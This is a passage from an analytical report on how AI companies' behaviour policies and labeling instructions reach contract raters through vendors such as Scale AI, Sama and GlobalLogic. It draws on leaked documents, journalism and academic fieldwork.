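In June 2025 Business Insider discovered that Scale AI ran projects for Meta, Google and xAI from Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The reporters reviewed thousands of pages in 85 documents. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) summarizes their findings. At least seven documents were confidential manuals for Google that described weaknesses of its chatbot Bard, such as trouble with complex questions, and gave contractors instructions for addressing them. Files for Meta included labeled audio clips that showed how expressive a chatbot's voice should be. Project Xylophone, one of at least ten xAI projects, had 700 prompts for improving conversation on a wide range of topics.

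These files are evidence that clients sometimes explain themselves. Contractors on the Bard projects could learn what Google thought was wrong with its product, which helps with cases that a manual doesn't cover. The audio clips could also convey a standard that is hard to put into words.

Anyone with the link could also edit some of the files, and so could have added a rule that no client had approved. Workers would have had no obvious way to notice. Scale responded by disabling public sharing and opening an investigation.

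Business Insider also described safety instructions for Meta that sorted prompts into two tiers. Contractors had to reject prompts in the first tier, which included hate speech and sexual content involving children. They could proceed with care on prompts in the second tier, which covered sensitive subjects such as conspiracy theories and eating disorders. The Scale material also included a 46-page safety document, so workers may have had to learn more than the list of tiers.

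Two months later, Reuters' *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025) revealed an internal document from the client's end of the chain, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document, which runs to more than 200 pages and defines what Meta's staff and contractors should accept from the company's chatbots.

The Standards draw much finer lines than the two tiers. Global News, which carried the Reuters report, gives several examples. If a user asks for a picture of "kids fighting", Meta accepts an image of a boy punching a girl in the face but not a realistic image of one small girl impaling another. If a user asks for a topless picture of Taylor Swift, the model may respond with a picture of Swift holding an enormous fish. A rater could not work out these rulings from common sense, so if an intermediary leaves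 them out, the rater cannot recover them.

Another difference is that Scale's tiers sort prompts, while Meta's Standards judge the model's responses. A contractor who rejects the request for a topless Swift under Scale's tiers creates no training example. A contractor using the Standards could compare a flat refusal with the picture of the fish, which would teach the model something about how to decline. Rejecting prompts still suits some projects, such as collecting harmless voice recordings, where the team has no use for the rejected prompts.

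The Standards mark the limit of what Meta will tolerate. Reuters also reported that they do not necessarily describe ideal or even preferable answers. A project manager who turned them into a guide for preference labels would need to explain this, or raters might treat two acceptable answers as equally good. GlobalLogic's raters face a similar problem when they learn only that an answer is not a safety violation.

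A written policy can also fail to express what the company says it wants. Meta's Standards permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. After Reuters asked about the passage, Meta removed it and called it an error inconsistent with its policies. A vendor that passed on the Standards word for word would have passed on the error. Any Scale contractors who read the ban on sexual content involving children broadly, and so also rejected romantic conversations with children, departed from the Standards but followed what Meta later described as its actual policy.

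Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor who studies how technology companies regulate speech, told Reuters that a platform letting users post troubling content is different from a company producing it. GlobalLogic's rule makes a similar distinction within a conversation, between the user's words and the model's. The comparison is imperfect because Gemini itself produces the text when it repeats a user's slur.

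Among these leaks, Meta's Standards and Scale's tiers come closest to representing the two ends of one chain, since both concern Meta's chatbots in 2025. Nobody has shown that one came from the other. Meta may have given Scale separate rules for each project, and the tiers may have come from Meta's data team, Scale or both.

It is even harder to tell whether Surge AI's safety guidelines reflect any lab's policy. Inc. magazine found them in a publicly accessible document in 2025, and they include rules on which subjects a chatbot may discuss. Surge replied that it was an old document the company had used for internal research. If that is right, the guidelines show how a vendor thinks a chatbot should behave, but not what any lab asked for. Even so, if staff later borrowed from them for a client's project, Surge's own judgments would reach the model as if they were the client's.

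### OpenAI's instructions in 2026

Several documents from OpenAI's projects leaked in September 2026. Cox's *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026) describes guides for hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations. For each task, a contractor reads the user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, and rates and critiques several answers. Contractors must escalate tasks that raise safety concerns or contain personal information. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) names an outside company, Crossing Hurdles, as one recruiter for the project.

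The summary and the critique make the labels easier to check. A preference label alone shows only which answer the rater preferred. On Project Lily, if someone reads the explanations, the lab can also see whether a rater misunderstood the request or understood it but applied the wrong standard, which need different fixes.

One of the guides defines an excellent answer as helpful, accurate and written in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". According to Cox, the contractors also train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and not to present itself as human. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) covers the same topics in more detail. On factual questions, the model should not change its answer to suit the user's opinion, though it may acknowledge why the user holds that opinion. It should give constructive criticism of a user's own work rather than praise.

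Suppose a user has quit a job to pursue a weak business plan and asks what ChatGPT thinks. ChatGPT could praise the user's courage and then explain why the plan will probably fail, or it could call the plan exciting and suggest a name for the company. Under the Model Spec, the first answer is clearly better. A rater who has only the phrase "appropriately warm" could choose either, because only the word "appropriately" separates kindness from flattery. The comparison shows how much a short summary leaves open. It doesn't prove that the raters lacked fuller guidance, because the phrase comes from a single sentence in one guide and the project's other material deals with sycophancy.

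*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes instructions for people who review other contractors' work. The instructions ban all AI tools, including Grammarly, AI translation and software that claims to detect AI writing. All three contractors whom Cox interviewed about OpenAI's projects knew that reviewers may not use AI. Mercor, which employed two of them, has the same ban in its contracts. A short rule that people are fired for breaking evidently reaches the workforce, even on projects that can involve more than ten thousand people, but some contractors used AI anyway.

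The reviewers' instructions also restrict what they may explain: "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI." The stated reason is that cheats will hide better if they know the signs, which include repetitive wording, many dashes and very fast work. The rule may catch more cheats, but an honest worker whose work shows these signs won't find out what to change. The people who wrote the instructions deliberately withheld this information from workers.

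OpenAI also left contractors to judge what was confidential in its work with Handshake AI, a vendor that collects examples of professional tasks. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* describes instructions to submit real documents, spreadsheets and code, together with the request that led to each. Contractors had to remove personal and proprietary information first, and OpenAI pointed them to a ChatGPT-based tool for this. The tool can help find names and account numbers, but whether a sales forecast is confidential depends on an employer's rules, which OpenAI may never have seen.

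### Instructions that labs have published

Labs have sometimes published their labeling instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) includes parts of the instructions for about 40 contractors who helped train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI revised the instructions repeatedly during the project. Contractors had to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness when they labeled training data, but had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

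OpenAI's researchers themselves changed the priorities between the two sets of instructions and explained the change in the paper. Without that explanation, which leaked documents usually lack, a reader might conclude that an intermediary had reversed the policy. A vendor could also easily have used outdated instructions. If it had reused the training instructions for the evaluation, it would have measured the wrong quality, even though those instructions had been correct some months earlier.

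DeepMind published the rules for Sparrow, the chatbot with the ban on medical advice, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese et al., 2022). The wording is that Sparrow should not give an impression of medical authority or expertise, and should not offer medical advice. The mention of authority helps with the ibuprofen question, because a bot that repeats the table on a packet and names the packet as its source claims little authority of its own. But even with the exact wording, a rater would have to guess or ask whether repeating the table is advice.

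When OpenAI released its first Model Spec in 2024, *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way* described it as high-level guidelines for human labelers. If labelers work directly from the published policy, no one rewrites it before it reaches them. The Project Lily guides suggest that OpenAI's contractors also get shorter texts for particular tasks, which is reasonable because a rater with a few minutes per answer cannot consult a long policy each time. OpenAI revises the Model Spec as it gathers feedback, and each revision can leave the shorter texts out of date until someone corrects them.

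Google's search manual shows that a company can publish detailed instructions for thousands of contract raters and keep using them. The rater instructions for Gemini became known only through leaks. After the Meta story, the programmer Willison (2025) wrote in a blog post that such internal documents are some of the best available accounts of how AI systems are likely to behave, and that labs should be more open about them. Publication would help show what happens to policy intent only if labs released both the policy and the task instructions, with dates.

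### Gaps in the documentary record

Reporters publish instructions that look strange, harmful or embarrassing, because a guide that faithfully repeats a client's policy is not news. Business Insider had thousands of pages from Scale but published only a small number of the rules. The published leaks therefore probably overstate how often instructions go wrong, and nobody can use them to calculate how often policy intent is lost.

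A document's status is also often uncertain. Surge's guidelines may never have applied to a client's project, and an open Scale file may have been a draft, a current manual or an outdated version. Meta changed its Standards after reporters asked about them, so even a genuine policy may describe only the period before the leak. Comparing texts from different months can make an ordinary update look like distortion.

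Press accounts also introduce small errors, which matter when an argument depends on whether a rule contained the word "unless". Engadget and Techzine both relied on TechCrunch for the skipping rule but quote it differently. Ticong reported that Google and xAI declined to comment on the Scale files and that Meta did not respond, which reverses Business Insider's account.

Some of the text is missing in every chain. Google's public policy and GlobalLogic's document are available, but Google's internal rules are not. Meta's internal standard is available, but there is no proof that Scale's tiers came from it. OpenAI's raters may have had guides that did not leak. Written instructions also omit what trainers add in meetings and what team leaders post in chat channels, and workers may rely on those remarks more than on the manual.

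## Interviews and fieldwork inside outsourcing firms

Leaked manuals don't include the briefings in which managers explain them to workers. A few academic researchers have sat in on briefings or interviewed the managers and workers involved. Most of the projects they followed involved photographs or video rather than chatbots, but their studies still provide the closest available view of a hand-off as it happens.

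### From the client's email to the briefing

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) draws on several weeks of fieldwork at two vendors in 2019 and on 24 interviews. One vendor employed about 200 data workers in Buenos Aires, mostly young people from very poor neighborhoods. The other was a small office in Sofia with three salaried staff and about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East. The interviewees also included managers at larger vendors and staff of a Berlin company that buys labeled images.

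In one project in Sofia, a Spanish client wanted annotators to mark damage on photographs of cars. It supplied the labeling software and a PDF with step-by-step instructions and example pictures. Eva, the vendor's founder, explained the PDF in English. Ali, an annotator who ran the project day to day, translated into Arabic for colleagues with weak English and watched everyone try the task. He then answered questions in a chat channel, checked the pictures daily, and called people back to the office if their work was inconsistent.

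The client's text reached the office unchanged, but some workers relied on Ali's spoken translation, and all of them relied on his answers. Only Eva had any idea what the labels were for, and she was partly guessing. She believed the client was building an app for reporting damage to insurers or car rental companies. Ali had not asked, though knowing the purpose would have helped him grade scratches. If the app was meant to estimate repair costs, a long shallow scratch and a short deep one might need different grades.

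A second Sofia project came with a much shorter brief. A local company emailed a request to draw a box around each face in a set of photographs and record the person's sex, age band and ethnicity, choosing from seven ethnicities. Ali told the researchers that this was easy because the email contained everything. With the email in front of him, he said that the label "woman" started at 15, although the email set the threshold at 16. The slip hardly matters, and he was speaking a second language, but readers can rarely compare a client's rule with a manager's restatement of it, as they can here.

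The age bands in the email shared end points, so a 16-year-old fitted two of them. Nobody asked Ali about this or anything else on the project, and he took this to mean that the task was clear. An intern at the company thought the staff asked no questions because they lacked the vocabulary to explain categories such as race and gender to people with a different mother tongue.

In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) describe how instructions reach workers at an Argentine vendor they call Alamo. Sometimes the client emails a PDF to an area manager, who passes it to a project manager. The project manager puts together a team and works closely with its leader. The team then holds a "criteria alignment" meeting, which one of Alamo's quality analysts said was meant to check that everyone thinks in the same way.

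Alamo's largest client, an e-commerce company, instead wrote its instructions jointly with Alamo's project managers and team leaders, who then answered the workers' questions. This lets the client object to a bad paraphrase before any worker reads it. The client also had Alamo's workers check the decisions of its content moderation software, a task that resembles applying a behavior policy. For this work it gave them the rules themselves, in handbooks containing each marketplace's terms and conditions, with examples of violations.

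Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022), in *Whose AI Dream?*, interviewed 25 annotators in India, ten people in several countries who managed annotation work, and twelve practitioners whose projects relied on the labels. New annotators usually got two weeks of general training, often from outdated material. A team leader then spent a few days introducing each project and passing on practical knowledge that the written material lacked. Under deadline pressure, companies sometimes skipped this briefing for people who joined halfway through a project. Two annotators recalled learning by sitting next to someone already on the project. A newcomer who learns this way can also pick up the colleague's misreadings of the rules.

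### Who answers the questions

At all of these vendors, most questions never reached the client. Elisabeth, a reviewer in Buenos Aires, told Miceli, Schuessler and Yang that she took annotators' questions to the team leader if she could not answer them herself. The leader could take them to the quality department, which could ask the client. Wang and colleagues found the same in India, where clients heard only about problems that the annotators, checkers and team leaders could not solve among themselves. The project lead then relayed the client's answer to the annotators.

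Answering questions locally saves the client from answering the same simple ones many times. But someone who answers a hard question locally is deciding a small part of the policy, and may not know what the client wants. If the answer sounds confident, nobody has a reason to send the question further up the chain.

On one project in Buenos Aires, staff tried to work out what a potential client wanted without asking. The client had tested several vendors by having them count and classify the vehicles in footage from a gas station, but it supplied no categories. The team settled on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks, and wondered whether ambulances needed their own category. Nati, the quality analyst, said they tried to guess what the client would value most. Some of the team disliked this freedom and worried about getting it wrong. Elisabeth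 recalled that even on an earlier project with clear instructions, she had been certain of her interpretation until the client rejected it.

An annotator in India was on a team that labeled grass beside roads. The client rejected the work because the labels did not separate dry grass from gravel, a distinction the guideline had not mentioned. He thought the distinction was pointless in some pictures, since a self-driving car keeps 30 centimeters away from any detected object and would never reach grass behind a fence. His superiors dismissed the argument as laziness.

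The client may have forgotten to write the rule down or thought of it only after seeing the labels, or the vendor may have left it out of the guideline. Neither the annotator nor his interviewers could know which. His objection also may not have been sound. It assumes that the labels serve only to keep a car from hitting things, but a client that also wanted to map the ground would need the gravel. He had inferred that purpose himself, as GlobalLogic's contractor inferred one for the rule about skipping prompts.

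Little information went up the chain. Only one of the 25 annotators told Wang and colleagues that a client had adopted a suggestion, which was about a magnifying-glass icon in the software. The twelve practitioners had no direct channel to the annotators and knew little about the annotators' training, although only two thought direct contact was unnecessary. One practitioner's company told its annotators how much their data had improved the model.

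After three rounds of checks, the Indian vendors typically reported accuracy of about 98 percent to their clients. That figure would not have revealed the missing gravel rule if the checkers had not heard of it either. Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) observed two other Indian annotation centers in the summer of 2022. In *Making Data Work Count*, they argue that clients use counts of tasks, time and errors to control the work, and that these counts leave little room for workers' judgment.

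### Platforms and longer chains

On open platforms, workers may have no manager to ask. Juan, who worked on a platform in Venezuela that Miceli and Posada call Workerhub, believed that asking anything in its official chat would get him banned. Tubaro and colleagues found that on marketplace platforms, even reporting a technical bug was so burdensome that workers sometimes gave up. Their comparison draws on 908 questionnaires from France, 294 from Madagascar and 2,428 from Spain and Latin America, and on several hundred interviews.

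They also explain why some clients pay for a managed firm instead of using a marketplace. If a task needs only volume and variety, such as recordings of many voices, brief contact with workers through a marketplace is enough. If workers must see confidential material or understand the client's technology, the client tends to choose a firm with managers and a stable staff. In Madagascar, such firms also supervised their workers and checked the output against the client's standards. By this logic, a lab with a subtle policy should prefer a managed vendor. But the study was not designed to test whether managed vendors preserve instructions better, and its authors warn that the countries cannot be compared strictly because the data differ so much.

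Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli (2023), in *The problem with annotation. Human labour and outsourcing between France and Madagascar*, reconstructed the full supply chains for two French products, a checkout terminal and a system for spotting shoplifters. They conclude that such products lengthen the outsourcing chain rather than remove the human work. Tubaro and colleagues add that people on the outskirts of Antananarivo watched the shops' cameras and did the detection themselves. A worker's judgment of what is "suspicious" therefore goes straight to a security guard in France, whereas in model training other people's labels might outweigh it. The evidence here covers who does the work and where, but not how the French companies defined suspicious behavior for these workers.

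Instructions can take a short route to workers even when the contractual chain is long. Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025), in *Data Work in Egypt*, surveyed several hundred platform workers, more of whom had used Microsoft's UHRS than any other platform. Workers reach UHRS through vendors such as Clickworker and Appen, which handle registration, payment and support. Because the tasks are on the client's own platform, the instructions may reach workers without any vendor rewriting them, while requests for help go to the vendor. The survey concentrated on pay and working conditions and did not trace how instructions reached its respondents.

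### Obedience to the client

Miceli and Posada have the largest collection of evidence about instructions. They read 210 instruction documents and interviewed 41 data workers from Alamo and three platforms in Venezuela, along with six managers and eight people who order data. They argue that data work has a "dispositif", the philosopher Michel Foucault's word for a network of texts, habits and objects that keeps a relation of power in place, and that this network delivers the client's view of the world very effectively, even to people who disagree with it. Their conclusion is almost the opposite of the theory that policy intent gets lost along the chain.

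Workers receive much of the client's instruction through software. A worker labeling an image usually picks from a menu of the client's categories and cannot add another. In one task, workers had to sort faces into "White", "African American", "Latinx or Hispanic", "Asian", "Indian" and "Ambiguous". This American scheme made little sense to many of the Latin American workers, but they could not submit any other label. Automated checks then compared each worker's answers with known answers, the majority's answers, and that worker's earlier ones.

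Several of the documents also contain threats that people who give low-quality responses will be banned and not paid. The Venezuelan workers earned about $20 a week on average and put the local minimum wage at the time at about $1 a month, so a ban was serious. A platform that the researchers call Tasksource put newcomers through an unpaid week-long "boot camp", where coaches told them to think like a machine.

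Some platform tasks dealt with hate speech, which chatbot policies also cover. Gonzalo, a Venezuelan worker, said that the real posts were less simple than the examples in the instructions. He expected the client not to count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, although a Latino would, and he knew that the client would mark his own reading wrong. In another task, the researchers found a cartoon they considered plainly antisemitic, but workers were instructed not to label that kind of content racist.

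The 2020 study describes a milder form of obedience, in which fear of a ban plays little part. Workers in Sofia and Buenos Aires mostly thought the labels were obvious and assumed that clients knew best what their own products needed. Many also found clear instructions helpful. Obedience isn't universal. One Egyptian respondent told Raymond and colleagues about refusing tasks that conflicted with personal morals, although three-quarters of those surveyed depended on platform income to pay their bills.

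Later publications agree with Miceli and Posada, but they overlap with earlier work in their researchers or fieldwork. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers and concluded that workers in insecure jobs put compliance with the client above their honest judgment. Posada and Ding Wang co-wrote that review, and Wang also led the Indian interviews and worked on the study of counting. Alamo appears to be the Buenos Aires vendor from the 2020 study, because the fieldwork dates, hourly wage and several interviewees' code names match. Miceli's dissertation, *Whose Truth?* (2022), again draws on vendors in Argentina and Bulgaria. The finding may well be right, but it rests on fewer workplaces than the number of publications suggests.

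### A letter without its reasons

According to Miceli and Posada, the client's instructions pass down the subcontracting chain intact, but without the client's reasons for them. They object to the client's view prevailing in this way, whereas a lab would be pleased that its rules had such force.

Policy intent is still lost when the reasons are missing, because workers need them when the wording does not settle a case. The loss happens earlier than the theory of long chains would predict. Sometimes a contract prevents managers from sharing the reasons. Alamo's managers once had to persuade workers to photograph their own and their relatives' identity documents for a project on detecting forgeries, but a confidentiality agreement kept the managers from saying much about how the client planned to use the pictures. Workers at Alamo told the researchers that they wished they knew more about clients'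 products because it would help them do the job better.

Which remedy helps depends on when the distinctions are lost. Suppose the client in the earlier invented example writes down 15 of its policy's 20 distinctions as rules, while the other five follow only from a purpose it doesn't share. If every link copies the rules perfectly, all 15 remain after one hand-off or four. Removing the intermediaries would then gain nothing, but adding a paragraph about the purpose might recover most of the missing five. If each hand-off also loses a tenth of the written rules, only about ten remain after four hand-offs (15 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 9.8), and both remedies would help.

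Miceli and Posada's own material shows that the meaning of written rules gets lost too. Two of the three Venezuelan platforms gave instructions only in English, and the third used automatic translations that contained errors. Most of the workers had limited English and relied on Google Translate or on guides written by other workers. One Tasksource worker was willing to follow the instructions but kept mislabeling parts of bathrooms, because the American categories did not match the fittings she knew and she could not tell what the words referred to.

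Policy intent was also lost without any vendor altering the instructions, when clients changed their minds and left outdated text in place. One task on sexual content began with still images, and the client later added videos without updating the instructions. A guide for labeling street scenes said that a person sitting on the ground was a "pedestrian". An update beneath it changed the label to "pedestrian lying down", but the old sentence remained, so workers who followed the document faithfully could have chosen either label.

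Obedient workers also made mistakes without knowing why. Rodolfo, another Tasksource worker, said that the platform expelled people who had followed the instructions thoroughly but missed what it wanted. Such expulsions should be rare if the instructions fully conveyed the client's view, unless the checks themselves were faulty. A worker can fully accept that the client decides what counts as hate speech and still not know what the client has decided. The interviews are strong evidence that workers accept the client's authority, but weaker evidence that the client's meaning reaches them, except where a menu enforces it.

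That exception limits how far the finding applies to chatbots. A list of six racial categories imposes the client's scheme on anyone who uses it. A rater comparing two chatbot answers may see only a choice between A and B, which doesn't convey any policy on medical advice or flattery. The policy has to reach the rater through the instructions, the training and the answers to questions, which is where the fieldworkers found misunderstandings. A fixed rubric is more like the list of categories because it forces a grader to consider each item, although the grader must still interpret the wording.

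For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten North American researchers, nine of whom had managed annotation projects. They distinguish between error, where workers do not follow the instructions, ambiguity, where the instructions do not determine the right label, and impossibility, where the data does not contain enough information to determine it. A label can also depend on personal values, or come from the wrong kind of annotator, such as a model used in place of the people whose preferences the team wanted. Retraining workers helps with errors but does not fix ambiguous instructions. They cite research in which managers often treated any low agreement between annotators as error and refused to pay.

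Workers who agree closely with one another may still share a misreading. If a clear instruction misstates what the client wanted, workers can follow it exactly and agree with one another, so the problem does not fit neatly under any of the five causes.

One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees described a project that compromised its purpose even though no vendor was involved. Her team was coding trial transcripts for sexual stereotypes about women. The coders could not agree on how to divide up exchanges full of interruptions, so the team enlarged the unit of text, expecting agreement to improve. A remark repeated three times within one exchange then counted only once, although the repetition might well affect the people listening. The team understood this loss, but a vendor that made the same change to raise its agreement score might not, and its client might see only the better score.

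### What the fieldwork leaves open

In these studies, hardly anyone changed a client's rule into a different one. Managers explained and translated requests, checked the results and answered questions, and at Alamo they helped write the instructions. This is some evidence against the idea that vendors steadily weaken a policy. But the researchers could not easily have detected a vendor rewriting a rule, because they seldom had both the client's original and the version that workers used. The 210 documents show what workers were told, and many probably came straight from clients, but they do not show what the client's staff had agreed before writing them.

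Access also shaped what the researchers saw. The vendors in Buenos Aires and Sofia hire people from disadvantaged groups as part of their mission, and the 2020 study chose such companies partly because they were the most open to visitors. A vendor that cuts corners is less likely to let an ethnographer in. Miceli and Posada found their Venezuelan interviewees through online worker groups, which leaves out isolated workers with nobody to explain a task to them. Wang and colleagues, who all worked at Google Research, interviewed people by video during the pandemic and could not watch them work. Most of the annotators they interviewed labeled images for self-driving cars.

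Instructions for labeling road images are also easier to pass on than a behavior policy, because people who disagree about where the gravel starts can look at the same photograph. A rule such as "be warm but do not flatter" has no such shared reference, so more depends on the explanation. The studies may therefore understate how much intent is lost in chatbot work. They may also overstate it, since a lab that pays experts $50 or more for a rating can afford better briefings than a client paying a few cents per image.

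The records needed to settle the matter may already exist. Alamo logs clients' changes to their instructions so that, if a client complains, it can prove it did what the client asked. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) used a different method, in which workers exercised their legal rights over personal data to obtain information for researchers to analyze. It identifies only two similar attempts to map these chains, one covering France and Madagascar and the other the United States. Personal data requests may not produce a client's guidelines. A log like Alamo's could show which line changed and when, but the researchers who worked there had signed an agreement not to reveal clients' identities or details of their models.

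## What workers on particular projects report

The fieldworkers mostly visited offices that labeled images. The fullest accounts of text and chatbot projects come from workers who spoke to journalists, often under pseudonyms because they feared losing the work. Workers have described four subcontracting chains in the most detail.

### OpenAI and Sama, 2021 to 2022

In late 2021 OpenAI wanted labeled examples of toxic text to train a detector that would filter ChatGPT's answers and help remove such text from later training data. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported that OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, and sent it tens of thousands of snippets. Sama, which has its headquarters in San Francisco, gave the work to about three dozen people in Kenya, split into one team each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.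 Junior labelers called agents did most of the work, and quality analysts checked it. Perrigo based this account on interviews with four of the workers and hundreds of pages of internal documents from both companies.

The chain was short enough for a labeler to ask OpenAI's researchers a question. In early March 2022, she asked whether to label a story as sexual violence if it begins with a rape but later leaves the victim's consent unclear. The document with her question shows no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment.

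The right label depends on what OpenAI wanted the detector to do. If it was meant to catch every passage that contains a rape, this one counts as sexual violence because of its opening. But if OpenAI wanted to treat sexual violence differently from other sexual text, it needed a rule for mixed passages. The question may have gone unanswered because Sama had already decided to end the work and delivered its last batch that month. Someone may also have answered her another way.

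Sama and its workers disagree about how much time workers had for such passages. Three workers told Perrigo that they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said it was 70. Passages ran from around 100 words to well over 1,000. A worker would have 2.2 minutes per passage at 250 a shift and nearly eight minutes at 70. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs more than four minutes to read 1,000 words. A worker with many long passages could have labeled 250 in a shift only by skimming, and so might have missed a change near the end of a story.

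OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets. It paid Sama $12.50 an hour under the contracts, while Sama's agents could earn commission for speed as well as accuracy. If OpenAI's statement is correct, the pressure to hurry came from Sama.

In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI, and it delivered a sample of 1,400 images for $787.50. Under OpenAI's internal codes, C4 meant child sexual abuse, C3 included rape and bestiality, and V3 meant graphic death, violence or serious injury. A billing document listed some of the delivered images as C4.

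Sama said its agreement had not mentioned illegal content, and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" referring to "some illegal categories" only after the work had begun. Sama's East African team raised concerns, and the company stopped the pilot and gave notice on all its other OpenAI projects. Sama also said the staff dealing with OpenAI had not vetted the request properly, and that it had dismissed people over this. OpenAI called the episode a miscommunication. It said it had never intended anyone to collect C4 material, did not need it for its filters, and told its own employees to avoid it. It also said it could not confirm what the images contained because it had not opened them.

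Both accounts could be true. OpenAI could have sent its whole list of categories so that the collectors would recognize what to leave out, and without a sentence such as "never collect C4", a reader could have taken the list for an order. OpenAI's staff could also have asked for the wrong category by mistake, or someone at Sama could have misread a clear instruction. The full wording of the additional instructions would show which of these happened, but only the few words that Sama quoted are public.

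### Remotasks and the clothing manual, 2023

Dzieza, who reported on Remotasks, signed up as a worker there in 2023 and took an unpaid course for a task code-named GFD Chunking. Engineers at an unidentified client sent requirements to Scale AI, whose Remotasks site passed them to workers as a course, a test and a manual that had grown to 43 pages.

The manual kept repeating the rule that workers should label real items that real people can wear. Dzieza still failed the first questions of the test. He assumed that a magazine photograph of a dress was not clothing, but the client wanted it labeled, along with reflections in mirrors. A shirt and its reflection look the same to a model, so labeling only one would make the training data inconsistent. A worker who knew this could have worked out both rules without reading them.

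Other rules are harder to derive. Workers had to label leggings but not tights, shoes but not flippers, and costumes but not armor. They had to leave out a towel even if someone was wearing it. Since people can wear flippers and towels, these exceptions contradict the main rule, and only someone who knew what the client planned to build could judge whether they made sense. In Marketplace's *Teaching AI to think like a human*, Dzieza also gave the example of chain mail, which a worker might or might not count as a shirt.

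The former Scale employee's account of arguing engineers suggests that some updates may have come from disagreement rather than from a failure in the client's model. If two engineers disagree about tights, the manual may contain the view of whichever one wrote to Scale last. Workers would then see the rules change for no apparent reason, even if Scale relayed every message faithfully. But the former employee was speaking about Scale's projects in general, so the clothing manual may have grown without any such argument.

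These instructions grew longer, whereas the theory of control loss predicts that a policy shrinks as it passes down the chain. The client started without a complete policy and found out what it wanted by looking at labels, so even a perfect copy of its first request would soon have been out of date.

Long instructions also take up workers' time. At two minutes a page, 43 pages take almost an hour and a half to read. Annotators told Dzieza that they sometimes spent hours on instructions and unpaid training, only for a project to end after a dozen tasks. Spread over 12 tasks, the reading would add about seven unpaid minutes to each, and some tasks paid only a few cents. Workers who skim save time, but they could be removed from the task if they guess wrong.

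Experienced workers could also avoid unclear tasks. One job involved labeling people who direct traffic, and Dzieza could not tell whether this included those eating lunch on the sidewalk. Victor, an annotator in Nairobi, told him everyone knew to stay away from that job because it was tricky and badly paid. If experienced workers avoid such a task, more of it will go to newcomers, who have the least idea what the client means.

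Scale told Dzieza that its economists analyze each project to make pay fair and competitive, and that it gave Remotasks a different name because clients demand confidentiality. Its replies did not address the quality of its instructions.

### GlobalLogic's raters, 2023 to 2025

GlobalLogic's subcontracting chain lengthened as Google's demand grew. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) describes Ricardo Levario, a former elementary school worker who joined GlobalLogic in May 2023 as one of the first 25 "super raters" for Google's AI products. By that summer GlobalLogic was hiring up to 20 people a week, and it then used staffing agencies to find more. A rater could therefore work on a Google product under GlobalLogic's guidelines while a third company paid the wages. Hayes Hightower Cooper, a rater interviewed for The Christian Science Monitor's *These English PhDs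 helped train Google's AI bot*, went 28 days without a paycheck because neither his agency nor GlobalLogic would take responsibility for it.

The agencies misinformed some recruits about the job, and one promised a Monitor reporter work with Google itself. But in the workers' accounts, the agencies only recruit and pay people, and no worker describes an agency rewriting a guideline. Adding agencies to the chain may have made the job worse without changing the guidelines.

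Some raters who worked on Google projects through GlobalLogic told the Guardian in 2025 that the rules changed too fast for them to apply consistently. If a rule reverses halfway through a batch, as GlobalLogic's rule on repeated slurs apparently did in early 2025, labels made under the old rule will contradict those made under the new one, even if every rater follows instructions. The lab can separate the two sets only if it knows which version each rater was using.

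Managers' priorities changed as well. Raters first heard that the job was about "quality versus quantity", and later that they should "just get the numbers done". Mariangela Mihai, an anthropologist who worked on Gemini, told The Christian Science Monitor that she got through 12,000 queries in four days with a team of four. If they shared the work equally, each person handled 750 a day, or one every 38 seconds in an eight-hour day. At an ordinary reading speed, that is enough time to read about 150 words, with none left for fact-checking.

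When raters disagreed, they held meetings to reach a consensus, and the more forceful rater tended to win. Suppose two raters independently judge whether answers are acceptable, and each is right 80 percent of the time. They will both be right in 64 percent of cases, both wrong in 4 percent, and disagree in the other 32 percent. If forcefulness has nothing to do with being right, the winner will be right in half of the disagreements, or 16 percent of all cases. Accuracy after the meetings is still 80 percent, but agreement has risen from 68 percent to 100. The lab gets data that looks more reliable, and it can no longer see which cases were difficult.

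Meetings could improve accuracy if the rater with the better argument usually won, or if someone who knew the policy settled the dispute. Allison Harbin, who has a doctorate in English, told the Monitor that the people with the final say on Gemini's ethics, and on disputes about how to word sensitive answers, were not ethicists. One such dispute was over a question asking why a rapidly aging population in Asia is a bad thing. To settle it well, a referee would have needed to know how Google wanted Gemini to treat a question with a debatable premise, as well as having expertise in ethics.

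In early 2025 GlobalLogic made it harder for raters to consult each other by banning the use of its social channels during working hours. Two weeks earlier, Levario and other union members had used those channels to send colleagues a survey about pay and conditions. By May, according to Fraizer, the company's content moderators were not allowed to ask each other too many questions, although it expected them to be 97 percent accurate. A moderator who has misread a rule that 4 percent of their cases depend on cannot reach that target, even with perfect work on the rest, and asking a colleague would be the quickest way to find the mistake.

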